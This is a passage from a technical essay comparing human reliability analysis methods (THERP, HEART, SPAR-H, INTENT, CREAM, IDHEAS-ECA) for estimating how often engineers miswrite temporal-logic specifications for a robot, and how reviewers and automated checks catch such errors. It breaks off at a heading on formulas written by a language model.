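Using the row for step 1 would also imply that the engineer is thirty times as likely to miswrite a requirement (0.003) as to misunderstand what the company wants (0.0001). (The ratio falls to between four and five if we compare means instead of medians.) That is hard to believe for the robot, whose owners have not decided whether one delivery can cover three orders, though it could be true of a simple request from a client who knows exactly what they want.

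### Matching the rows to the six steps

One part of step 1 does have a good match. A manager may tell the engineer several wishes in a meeting, and the engineer may forget one. Swain and Guttmann's HEP for forgetting any particular item of an oral instruction rises with the number of items, from 0.001 for one item to 0.003 for two, 0.01 for three, 0.03 for four and 0.1 for five. If the listener writes the items down, the HEP is 0.001. These values cover only wishes that somebody stated.

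Copying is the closest match. In an industrial study, skilled machinists copied six-digit numbers from their own handwriting onto a form with an error rate of 0.004. The formula G(order → F delivered) is about as long, with seven symbols if each proposition and bracket counts as one. Swain and Guttmann thought 0.004 was pessimistic for a plant, because the machinists were busy with a series of calculations and paid little attention to the copying. They preferred 0.002 for reading and recording a display of up to four digits. The machinists' rate may be the better guide for an engineer retyping a formula in the middle of other work.

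| Step | Nearest row | HEP | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what is wanted | Forgetting an oral instruction | 0.001 to 0.1 | Close, for stated wishes |
| | Diagnosing an abnormal event in 60 minutes | 0.0001 | Analogy only |
| 2. State it in structured English | Omitting or miswriting an item | 0.003 each | Close for slips; ambiguous wording is out of scope |
| 3. Define the propositions | None | None | None |
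| 4. Write the formula | Omitting or miswriting an item | 0.003 each | Fair for slips; misconceptions are out of scope |
| | Simple arithmetic | 0.01 to 0.03 | Analogy |
| 5. Check it | Not following a policy when nobody checks | 0.01 | Close, for skipping the check |
| 6. Enter it in the training tool | Copying a six-digit number | 0.004 | Close for retyping; a misunderstood keyword is out of scope |

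For step 5, the tables have a row for skipping the check but none for reading one's own formula and missing the error. The rows on finding errors mostly cover one person checking another's work.

No row covers step 3, where the engineer might define "delivered" so that it becomes true too early. Chapter 20 has HEPs for misreading an indicator, overlooking it or looking at the wrong one. All of them rest on the assumption that the indicator means what the operator thinks it means. The valve light at Three Mile Island violated that assumption, and a designer was responsible. Swain and Guttmann describe the final handbook as a way to assess errors that affect safety equipment in nuclear plants. They also hoped it would help users recognise designs that make errors likely, but recognising such a design is different from estimating how often designers produce one.

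An analyst who uses only the close and fair matches can still estimate the probability of slips in writing. If each requirement is one item that leads to one formula, omitting and miswriting together contribute 0.006 at step 2 and another 0.006 at step 4, and copying contributes 0.004 at step 6, for a total of 0.016 per requirement. If the errors are independent, a project with 25 requirements has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.016)²⁵, or about 33%, of containing at least one slip before anyone checks the work. That is more than a hundred times the 0.003 used so far in place of p, and it excludes errors from misunderstanding the company or the logic.

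## What other HRA methods assign to reasoning and judgment

The 33% estimate from THERP covers slips but not misunderstanding, because the handbook has no row for an engineer who misunderstands what an operator means. Several later methods give HEPs for interpreting, diagnosing and planning. We can compare these methods by using each to score the same engineer on the same step, writing the formula.

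Suppose the company and the engineer have settled the English sentence: after any order, a delivery eventually happens, and the robot stays out of the bay until a supervisor clears it, even if the clearance never comes. A correct formula is

G(order → (F delivered ∧ (¬in_bay W cleared)))

The engineer works under these conditions:

- They have taken a course in LTL and used it for three months.
- The formula nests several operators.
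- Nothing on the screen shows which behaviour the formula permits.
- Time, stress, the written guide to the notation and everything else are ordinary.

The analyst excludes checking by other people from the score. For comparison, THERP's rows for omitting and miswriting an item give an error probability of 0.006 for this step, and its multiplier of 2 for a novice on a dynamic task raises that to 0.012.

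### HEART: a nominal value for complex tasks

Jerry Williams, a British human-factors specialist, proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985 for use in any industry. The analyst starts by choosing one of nine generic task types. Williams's original values, with their 5th and 95th percentiles, are:

| Generic task type | Nominal HEP | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| A. Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.97 |
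| B. Changing a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| C. Complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| D. Fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| E. Routine, highly practised, rapid task needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| F. Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
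| G. Completely familiar, well-designed, highly practised routine task | 0.0004 | 0.00008 to 0.009 |
| H. Responding to a system command with automated supervision | 0.00002 | 0.000006 to 0.0009 |
| M. Anything that fits no other description | 0.03 | 0.008 to 0.11 |

Type C is clearly the best fit for writing a nested formula, and its HEP is more than fifty times THERP's default of 0.003. The bounds are surprisingly narrow for a category that could include both surgery and tax law. It is hard to believe that 90% of such tasks have HEPs between 0.12 and 0.28.

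The analyst then picks the error-producing conditions that apply, from a list of 38. Each has a maximum multiplier E, and the analyst judges what proportion P of the full effect is present, from 0 to 1:

HEP = nominal HEP × [(E₁ − 1)P₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1)P₂ + 1] × …

If the result exceeds 1, the analyst takes it as 1. HEART's list has a multiplier of 3 for an inexperienced operator and 4 for a task with no clear, timely confirmation that an action had the intended effect. Taking half of each effect for the engineer gives

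0.16 × [(3 − 1)0.5 + 1] × [(4 − 1)0.5 + 1] = 0.16 × 2 × 2.5 = 0.8.

An HEP of 0.8 would mean that four out of five formulas are wrong. This figure depends heavily on the two proportions, which HEART has no scale for measuring. If both were 0.1, the HEP would be about 0.25, and if both were 1, the formula would give 1.92. The analyst may also be counting some of the difficulty twice, since inexperience and poor feedback are part of what makes a task demand "a high level of comprehension". An analyst who doubted that HEART's complex tasks resemble logic could use type M instead, which gives 0.15 with the original proportions.

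The multipliers have more research behind them than THERP's do. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe a search of some 25,000 papers and other sources for experiments that varied one of the conditions. Only 180 papers met their requirements of usable error counts, at least ten people per condition, and participants representative of the working population. For each condition, Bell and Williams looked at how the results clustered and estimated a worst case, using expert judgment to deal with outliers.

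Bell and Williams kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, revised six and added two conditions, distraction (up to 4) and time of day (2.4). They kept some multipliers only because they had found nothing to contradict them, including the one for a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, which they say nobody has studied systematically. One revision that matters for notation raised the multiplier for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings from 1.2 to 3, although Bell and Williams had found only a few relevant studies. Greenman and colleagues' students met this problem in the tool whose keyword "after" meant "in the next state".

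Bell and Williams conclude that the effects exist and that any doubt is about their size. That is reasonable for conditions like time pressure, where their multiplier is about 11, but an analyst needs the size to estimate an HEP. They also test each multiplier separately, which doesn't establish that multipliers of 2 and 2.5 can be multiplied to give 5 when both conditions affect the same person.

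### SPAR-H: diagnosis and action

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H (the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published the current version in 2005. It assigns a nominal human error probability of 0.01 to diagnosis, which covers interpretation and planning, and 0.001 to action. If a task involves both, the analyst scores them separately and adds the results.

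Eight PSFs then multiply the nominal HEP. These are the multipliers for the engineer:

| PSF | Range for diagnosis | Engineer's rating | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 to 10 | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Stress | 1 to 5 | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Complexity | 0.1 to 5 | Moderately complex | 2 | 2 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 to 10 | Low (under six months) | 10 | 3 |
| Procedures | 0.5 to 50 | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
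| Ergonomics and human-machine interface | 0.5 to 50 | Poor | 10 | 10 |
| Fitness for duty | 1 to 5 | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Work processes | 0.8 to 2 | Nominal | 1 | 1 |

If the time is inadequate or the person is unfit for duty, the analyst sets the HEP to 1. Rating the interface as poor is debatable, because SPAR-H's examples are problems such as bad labels and instruments that operators cannot see from where they work. An editor that never shows what a formula means seems similar enough to qualify.

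For diagnosis the multipliers combine to 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which cannot be a probability. When three or more PSFs have multipliers above 1, SPAR-H therefore requires a correction. With N for the nominal HEP and C for the product of the multipliers,

HEP = N × C / [N × (C − 1) + 1].

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error, rather than its probability, by C. Here the nominal odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 200 gives odds of about 2 to 1, so the HEP is 0.67. For action, C is 60 and the HEP is 0.057.

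In this example, the rule gives a harder task a lower HEP. If the formula were simple, only two PSFs would have multipliers above 1, so the analyst would not apply the correction. The HEP for diagnosis would then be 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.67 for the harder task. Applying the correction in both cases would remove this anomaly and give about 0.5 for the simple formula.

The time multiplier in SPAR-H is a bigger problem. It is 0.01 for diagnosis when a person has more than twice the usual time and over half an hour to spare. A relaxed deadline would reduce the engineer's HEP from 0.67 to 0.02. Like THERP's diagnosis table, this reduction makes sense for a control-room crew but not for an engineer with a misconception about U. An analyst who uses SPAR-H for specification writing should probably keep the time multiplier at 1 unless the deadline is short.

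Most of SPAR-H's multipliers trace back to THERP, so agreement between the two methods on a task is weak evidence that either is right.

### INTENT: errors in the thinking

THERP includes errors of commission, but only errors of selection and execution, such as picking the wrong control or misreading a display. In *INTENT*, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) argue that it leaves out errors of intention, in which people do what they meant to do and the fault is "more in the thinking than in the doing". Confusing U with W is an error of this kind, as are the paper's examples of misunderstanding how parts of a system are related and applying a rule of thumb where it doesn't fit.

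Gertman and colleagues describe an earlier shortcut by H. Ujita, who took errors of commission to be a tenth as likely as errors of omission, and errors of intention to be a tenth as likely as errors of commission. With an omission rate of 0.003, the rate for errors of intention is 0.00003. Gertman and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that one rate could fit every kind of mistaken intention.

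They first searched a computerized bank of nuclear failure rates, which contained no errors of intention. They then went through more than 250 incident reports from 1985 to 1990 in which human error was the root cause, and discarded simple omissions and badly executed steps. From these sources, and from systematic questions about where a person's reasoning could go wrong, they compiled a list of 20 errors. The reports helped them decide which errors to include, but they couldn't calculate HEPs from the reports because there was no count of opportunities for error.

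Seven human-factors specialists supplied the numbers. For each error they marked two points on a logarithmic scale, one for a situation in which every relevant condition is as good as possible and one in which every condition is badly degraded. Each specialist decided which conditions were relevant. Gertman and colleagues had considered a more structured method called SLIM, but it needs reference tasks with known error rates, and they could not find any. Of the 20 errors, these come closest to the work of specifying a robot's behaviour:

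| Error | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the symptoms but interpreting them incorrectly | 0.0042 | 0.10 |
| Reaching a wrong conclusion because goals compete | 0.0089 | 0.17 |
| Acting wrongly because of inadequate communication | 0.0033 | 0.20 |
| Judging poorly because the task demands too much | 0.029 | 0.29 |
| Violating a procedure and devising one's own formulas | 0.0016 | 0.047 |

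The last row describes plant staff who do rough calculations instead of using the formulas in the procedure, and has nothing to do with logic. Misreading the U operator is more like noticing a symptom and interpreting it incorrectly, because the engineer sees the symbol but gives it the wrong meaning.

To get a value between the two bounds, the analyst rates 11 PSFs from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), multiplies each rating by a weight for that PSF and error, and adds the products. The specialists also supplied the weights, which sum to about 100 for each error, so the total score x lies between 100 and 500. Gertman and colleagues then assume that scores are spread evenly across sites and that HEPs follow a lognormal distribution with the two bounds as its 95th and 5th percentiles. A site at a given percentile of the scores gets the HEP at the opposite percentile:

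HEP = exp{ [(ln UB − ln LB) / 3.29] × Φ⁻¹[(500 − x) / 400] + (ln UB + ln LB) / 2 }

UB and LB are the upper and lower bounds. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve.

Suppose the analyst gives the engineer a 1 for the interface, a 1 for experience, a 2 for the level of thought the task requires, and a 3 for everything else. With the weights for misinterpreting symptoms, the score is 249. The percentile is then (500 − 249) / 400, or about 0.63, and Φ⁻¹ is 0.325. With bounds of 0.10 and 0.0042, the HEP is

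exp(0.964 × 0.325 − 3.888) = 0.028.

If every rating were 3, the HEP would be 0.021, so the engineer's poor conditions raise the INTENT estimate by only about a third. Under SPAR-H, the same conditions raise the HEP for diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.67. INTENT averages the ratings of its conditions, so a couple of bad ratings have little effect when the other nine or so are ordinary.

An example from Gertman and colleagues shows how little the weights matter. In it, staff at a plant devise their own formulas, and the calculation uses the bounds for that error but mistakenly uses the weights for a different one. Correcting the weights changes the score from 257 to 263 and leaves the HEP at 0.011.

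Treating the bounds as percentiles is doubtful, because the specialists were imagining the best and worst conditions they could think of, not estimating the HEPs that only one site in twenty would fall below or exceed. The formula also fails near the ends of the scale. A score of 120 gives the upper bound, lower scores give HEPs above it, and a score of exactly 100 gives an infinite HEP.

The HEPs also apply only once people are in a situation where the error is easy to make. Gertman and colleagues consider rates of 0.01 to 0.1 realistic in such situations, but they say the situations are infrequent. An analyst who uses 0.028 for every formula assumes that each one is easy to misread. That is plausible for the robot's rule about clearance, where "until" is the natural word to use, but much less plausible for G ¬(in_bay ∧ person_in_bay). Gertman and colleagues advised using the bounds cautiously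 until field data could replace them.

### CREAM

Erik Hollnagel published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998. In its basic form, the analyst rates nine working conditions and counts how many help or harm performance. The analyst then uses the counts to assign one of four levels of control over the work, each with a range of HEPs. The engineer, with perhaps one harmful condition, would fall under "tactical" control, which has a range of 0.001 to 0.1.

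The extended form gives separate nominal HEPs for different kinds of failure, including 0.01 for making an inadequate plan and 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis. An engineer who writes U instead of "weak until" has arguably made both errors, so the choice of label can change the nominal estimate by a factor of 20.

### IDHEAS-ECA and its database

The NRC has worked on a replacement for these methods since the late 2000s. Xing and Chang (2018) explain in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* that it did so because about fifty HRA methods existed worldwide, and estimates varied both between methods and between analysts using the same one. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, describes the version for everyday use. NRC staff have since applied it to several of the most risk-significant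 human failure events in the agency's plant models, according to NRC's *IDHEAS-ECA Evaluations of SPAR Model Human Failure Events*.

IDHEAS-ECA divides an action among five "macrocognitive functions", which are broad kinds of mental and team work: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. A failure of any one can cause the human failure event. In the general methodology, Xing and Chang break each function down further, into failures that somebody could observe. Their list has a plausible entry for every error discussed so far:

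| Error in the robot's specification | Function | Nearest failure in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the G by a slip | Action | Failing to carry out a simple action |
| Reading U as "weak until" | Understanding | Selecting an incorrect mental model |
| Connecting "delivered" to the wrong sensor | Detection | Attending to the wrong source of information |
| Leaving out the deadline | Decision-making | Failing to evaluate a decision's side effects |

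This improves on THERP, which has no row for the last three. An analyst can at least record the misconception as a misconception. But the match is only in the wording, since Xing and Chang's examples of a failed mental model include not noticing that a procedure no longer suits the situation.

The HEP has two parts. One, Pt, is the probability that the person runs out of time, which the analyst works out from the distributions of time available and time required. The other, Pc, is the probability of a cognitive failure when there is enough time. The overall HEP is

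1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

Separating Pt from Pc avoids the problem with SPAR-H's time multiplier. An engineer with no deadline has a Pt of nearly zero, but the extra time does not reduce Pc.

To find Pc, the analyst takes a base HEP for each relevant failure, which depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. The other 17 of the method's 20 influencing factors, such as training and the interface, supply weights. As in the simplified model that Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, built to resemble IDHEAS-ECA, each weight contributes only its excess over 1:

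HEP = base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …]

Combining SPAR-H's three multipliers for diagnosis in this way would give 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 20, whereas multiplying them gives 200. The engineer's HEP would be 0.2 instead of 0.67. Neither rule has been shown to describe people who write formulas.

The base HEPs and weights come from IDHEAS-DATA. An earlier draft, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes the data sources as nuclear operations and simulators, work in other industries, published experiments and expert judgment. Three of its 27 tables hold the base HEPs, 17 hold the weights, and the others cover matters such as the lowest achievable HEPs, recovery and the time people need. The NRC released the current edition, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook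 and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* that July.

None of the 27 tables is devoted to writing rules or understanding a formal notation. Xing and colleagues arranged the tables by influencing factor, not occupation, so any experiment on comprehension would most likely be in the table on task complexity. But Radziszewski and Sakurahara describe the database as built mainly from simulator data and other sources specific to conventional reactors. They worry that it will have too little data even for newer reactors with more automation, which are far more like conventional reactors than a warehouse robot's specification is.

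To test how much sparse data adds to uncertainty in the human error probability (HEP), they generated 21 artificial records, each with a number of errors and a number of trials, and fitted the simplified model to them. In three test cases, the 95th percentile of the HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They estimate that this ratio can reach 5 to 10 when fewer than three records support an important factor. For a lognormal distribution, a ratio of 10 corresponds to an error factor of about 3.

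These ranges are too optimistic for the engineer. Radziszewski and Sakurahara assumed in advance that no weight could exceed 5, so even a factor with no data could not make much difference. SPAR-H has multipliers as high as 50. The calculation also depends on the records describing the task in question. More records of operators reading procedures would narrow the range but would not make it more relevant to LTL.

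### The same engineer, seven answers

An IDHEAS-ECA score for the engineer would depend on which plant situation the analyst considered comparable to writing nested temporal operators. The other methods give these values:

| Method | How the analyst classifies the step | HEP per formula |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | Omitting or miswriting an item | 0.012 |
| CREAM, basic form | Tactical control | 0.001 to 0.1 |
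| INTENT | Misinterpreting a symptom | 0.028 |
| SPAR-H | Action | 0.057 |
| HEART | Miscellaneous task | 0.15 |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis | 0.67 |
| HEART | Complex task | 0.8 |

The highest single value is 67 times the lowest. Part of this difference is legitimate, since THERP's 0.012 counts only slips and the higher values are meant to include faulty reasoning. But the engineer and the conditions are the same in every row, and HEART's two values still differ by a factor of five and SPAR-H's by a factor of twelve, only because the analyst labeled the task differently.

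The labels are hard to apply because writing a formula involves thinking and doing at once. The two are easier to separate in a control room, where a crew first works out that there is a leak and then closes a valve. Someone writing G(order → …) is usually still deciding what the sentence means while typing it. SPAR-H's rule for mixed tasks would add the two values to give about 0.73, and most of that would still come from the estimate for reasoning.

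Much of the remaining spread comes from how the methods combine the conditions. Before any adjustment, SPAR-H's value for diagnosis is 0.01, and INTENT's value for misinterpretation, with ordinary ratings, is about twice that, at 0.021. After adjustment for inexperience, complexity and poor feedback, SPAR-H's value is 24 times INTENT's. The experiments behind HEART suggest that such conditions matter, which counts against INTENT's heavy averaging, but they don't support multiplying several large factors together either.

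Averaging the seven answers would not help, because the methods are not independent and none of their numbers came from people writing specifications. Most of SPAR-H's multipliers come from THERP, and two of INTENT's developers, Gertman and Blackman, also helped develop SPAR-H.

For the project with 40 formulas, and assuming independent errors, an HEP of 0.012 gives a 38% chance that at least one formula is wrong. At 0.028 the chance is 68%, at 0.057 it is 90%, and at 0.15 or above it is practically certain. Each of these is a reason not to train the robot on unchecked formulas, so a company can decide whether to pay for checking without settling which method is right. The disagreement matters more when the company decides how much checking to pay for, because the expected number of wrong formulas ranges from about half a formula to 32 of the 40.

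## Crediting reviewers and automatic checks

All of these estimates are for formulas that nobody has checked. In HRA, recovery means detecting and correcting an error before it has consequences. Kelly and Boring write that it can come from a second checker, an alarm or an automatic safety system.

The simplest way to credit a second checker is to multiply the two people's error probabilities. If the engineer's slips make a formula wrong with probability 0.006 (THERP's value for omitting or miswriting an item), and a reviewer overlooks the error with the same probability, only 0.000036 of formulas end up wrong, or about one in 28,000. Swain and Guttmann called an even smaller product, 0.003 × 0.003, "an unbelievably low figure for most human actions". Multiplying assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to fail when the engineer has failed. THERP has a set of equations for dependence, the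 degree to which one failure makes the next more likely.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

N is the reviewer's own HEP, the probability that the reviewer would fail if their work were independent of the engineer's. Swain and Guttmann suggest starting from the HEP for doing the work when a person's checking accuracy is unknown, so N here is 0.006. The last column assumes that errors in different formulas are independent.

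| Dependence | Probability that the reviewer fails, given that the engineer has | With N = 0.006 | Chance of at least one uncaught slip in 40 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.006 | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.056 | 1.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.148 | 3.5% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.503 | 11% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 21% |

Each of the three middle equations gives a value a fixed fraction of the way from N to 1. For low dependence the fraction is 1/20, so the value is N + (1 − N)/20, which simplifies to (1 + 19N)/20. This is equivalent to assuming that the reviewer is certain to repeat the engineer's failure one time in 20 and works independently the rest of the time.

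When N is small, the dependence level matters much more than N does. Even a reviewer with N equal to zero would miss 5% of the errors under low dependence and 50% under high dependence. Multiplying N by ten, from 0.006 to 0.06, raises the reviewer's failure probability only from 0.056 to 0.107 under low dependence and from 0.503 to 0.53 under high dependence. Moving from low to high dependence at N = 0.006 multiplies it by about nine. If N were 0.3, the failure probability would be 0.3 under zero dependence and 0.65 under high dependence, so the level would matter much less. Measured error rates for people reading formulas without any aids are much closer to 0.3 than to 0.006.

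Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions because the results looked believable, rather than deriving them from error counts. They first tried a logarithmic scale, but under low dependence it gave two tasks with HEPs of 0.003 a joint probability of 0.00004, which they thought unrealistic. They also tried steps of about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but found the jump from zero to low dependence much too large. They described the fractions they chose as interim values and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. Hamza finds in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (2024) that many later methods, including SPAR-H, still use this model or a version of it.

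### Choosing a level

Bell and Swain tell the analyst to consider first whether the two actions are unrelated (zero dependence) or certain to fail together (complete dependence). If neither is true, the analyst chooses low dependence when the situation is much closer to zero, high when it is very close to complete, and moderate when neither is clearly the case. They say there are "no cut-and-dried rules". In their example, one operator works the control panel while another, busy on the telephone, is supposed to notice mistakes. They judged that the second operator would mostly rely on the first and would catch about half the errors, which corresponds to high dependence.

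According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence rises when tasks are close together in time or space, when they are related in function, and when the people have similar status, training and responsibilities. An analyst who is in doubt should choose the higher level. Hamza points out that it also matters who checks whom. A supervisor checking an operator in a new crew might have low dependence, but an operator checking the supervisor might have high dependence, because people avoid questioning their superiors. SPAR-H's worksheet never produces zero dependence. It also requires at least moderate dependence for the third error in a series and high for the fourth, so each extra reviewer earns less credit.

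The most useful example for formulas is Swain and Guttmann's discussion of income tax. If someone adds a column of figures twice in a row in the same order, dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes dependence low, and waiting a day makes it practically zero, because the person has forgotten the first calculation. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably read it the same way the next day, so dependence for that error is high or complete. If a customer gives an accounting firm a wrong but believable record of expenses, the firm's work depends completely on that record, however good the firm's arithmetic is.

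The robot's three errors need different levels of dependence for the same reason. If the missing outer G was a slip, a colleague who reads the formula the next day has a fair chance of noticing it, so low or moderate dependence seems reasonable. A reviewer who also thinks that U means "weak until" will approve the wrong operator however carefully they read. When the deadline is missing from both the English sentence and the formula, dependence is complete because a reviewer who compares the two, like the accounting firm, can't detect the error.

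Putting the reviewer in a different building does not correct a misconception the reviewer shares with the writer. In an appendix to the handbook, the Sandia statistician R. G. Easterling distinguishes the direct influence of one task on another from common causes that affect both. He calculates the probability that both tasks fail under each common condition and averages over the conditions.

Suppose that one company in five sends its staff on a course that teaches the wrong meaning of U. Staff from that course get the robot's clearance rule wrong 95% of the time, and everyone else gets it wrong 1% of the time. The engineer and the reviewer work for the same company and took the same course, but never speak to each other. The probability that the engineer is wrong is

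0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.198,

and the probability that both are wrong is

0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.181.

If the engineer is wrong, the probability that the reviewer is wrong too is therefore 0.181 / 0.198, or 0.91. For a reviewer from a company picked at random, it would be 0.198. Even THERP's equation for high dependence gives only 0.60, which would be too low here.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

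The best-known experiment on shared errors concerns N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the results. If the versions fail independently, the vote should be far more reliable than any one version. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

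Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate reference program.

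The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Programs from Virginia and Irvine also failed together, although they were written on opposite sides of the country.

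Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and his colleagues disputed the experiment's relevance. They argued that the students had not followed the strict development process the technique requires, and that a better process would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested the assumption of independence and had never concluded that the technique was useless. Their narrower claim seems right. A stricter process might well reduce the number of shared faults, but an analyst cannot assume it reduces them to the level expected under independence.

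Knight and Leveson later analyzed the faults with Susan Brilliant and found two reasons why programs failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs. The second reason matters for formulas because an engineer and a reviewer who share no misconception may still both get a deeply nested "until" wrong.

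A company can have a second engineer write the formula from the English sentence without seeing the first version, and use a program to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. This will expose most slips, because two people rarely drop the same operator by accident. It will miss a misreading that both engineers share or a deadline that the sentence leaves out. Still, this method probably deserves more credit than ordinary review, since a reviewer who starts from the finished formula may tend to accept it.

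### How often operators catch errors

Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, counted how often people in simulated control rooms corrected their errors. They did the work at Idaho National Laboratory for the NRC, using two sets of data. In the first, Korean researchers had recorded licensed crews in full-scale simulators, where operators could correct themselves or be corrected by colleagues. In the second, students and licensed operators worked alone on simplified simulators, so that any correction was their own. Adding up the counts for the different simulators gives:

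| Kind of task | Errors by crews | Corrected | Errors by individuals | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | 44 | 21 | 43 | 1 |
| Interpreting the situation | 9 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Planning and giving instructions | 229 | 63 | 69 | 7 |
| Carrying out actions | 97 | 19 | 107 | 13 |
| Total | 379 | 105 | 229 | 21 |

Crews corrected 28% of their errors, and people working alone corrected 9%. The licensed operators who worked alone are a fairer comparison for the crews, and they corrected 19% of their errors (15 of 79). The remaining difference suggests that colleagues help modestly, though some of it may come from the different simulators and tasks.

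These rates are much lower than analysts often assume. Park and colleagues cite an established method that multiplies an HEP by 0.1 for self-review, which assumes that people catch nine in ten of their own errors, and by 0.5 for an extra crew member. They suggest that these multipliers may need adjusting. Crews left 72% of their errors uncorrected, which falls between high and complete dependence on THERP's scale.

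The counts have limits. Park and colleagues treat every error as one opportunity for recovery, and operators might have corrected more errors if the sessions had lasted longer. Only 19 errors involved interpreting the situation, the category closest to misunderstanding a logical operator in LTL. But the operators corrected just two of those 19, which fits the idea that people have trouble noticing their own mistakes.

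Park and colleagues also looked at when people working alone corrected themselves. Some did so within seconds by looking again at the procedure or the display. Others didn't notice the error until they had to repeat the task or do a related one as part of the procedure. An engineer who has finished a formula has no later step that returns to the same question unless the company adds one.

### What automatic checks can catch

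In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a surprise can expose an error that repetition would not. A technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then calibrates three instruments with it. The first seems to need adjusting, so the technician adjusts it. When the second needs the same adjustment, Swain and Guttmann estimate that the technician will become suspicious and recheck the test equipment 90% of the time. An automatic check can surprise an engineer in a similar way by showing what a formula does, rather than relying on someone to reread it.

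An analyst should credit a check only for the errors it can reveal. In Bell and Swain's coolant-leak example, an alarm warns the crew that a water tank is running low, and the operator misses it only 5% of the time. Crediting the alarm lowers the total probability of failure only from 0.082 to 0.073, because most of the possible errors have nothing to do with the tank.

Satisfiability is the simplest check on a formula's meaning. A program looks for any history that would make the formula true, and reports an error if there is none. This catches contradictions, but it would miss all three of the robot's faulty formulas because they are satisfiable. The engineer can find more errors by checking a formula together with a scenario. No history satisfies both ¬in_bay U cleared and G ¬cleared, so the program would show that the first formula rules out a day without clearance, but only if someone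 thinks to check such a day.

A model checker is a program that searches every possible behaviour of a model of the system for one that violates the formula. If the model of the warehouse includes days without clearance, the checker will report a violation in which the robot correctly stays out of the bay forever. That should alert the engineer to the wrong "until". The other two errors make the formula too weak, and a weaker formula is easier to satisfy, so the checker is less likely to report a violation.

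Vacuity checking flags a formula that passes even though part of it makes no difference to the result. Suppose every day in the model begins without an order. Then order → F delivered is true whatever the robot does, and it stays true if "F delivered" is replaced with something impossible. A vacuity checker would flag this, and the engineer would probably find the missing G. If some days in the model begin with an order, the delivery affects the result, and the checker may report nothing.

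A program can also generate example traces and show which ones the formula accepts. A person then judges whether the company would agree. This check catches the dropped G if one trace has its first order later in the day and no delivery. A short trace can also reveal that the formula accepts one delivery for three orders, but a trace of ten snapshots is too short to show a delivery that comes a year late.

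Simulation comes last, after the robot has trained on the formula. It is the best chance of finding the missing deadline, because someone may see a customer waiting even if nobody had thought about deadlines. But training often gives more weight to early rewards than to later ones, so the robot may deliver promptly in the simulator even though the formula doesn't require it to, and the omission may go unnoticed.

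| Check | Dropped G | Wrong "until" | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | No | Only with an added scenario | No |
| Model checking | No | Yes, if clearance can fail to come | No |
| Vacuity | Yes, if no day begins with an order | Rarely | No |
| Example traces | Yes, with a late order | Yes, with no clearance | Shared deliveries, but not long delays |
| Simulation | Yes, if the robot stands idle | Yes, if the robot seeks clearance | Yes, if deliveries are visibly late |

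A model checker compares the system with the formula, so it can't detect whether the formula matches what the company wanted. Neither can a mathematical proof. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a human review of 300 programming problems with formal specifications, which found specification errors in 14. For nine of the 14, someone had proved before the review that an executable version of the specification agreed with the formal one. The two versions did agree, because both were wrong in the same way.

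### Approving a formula that a language model wrote

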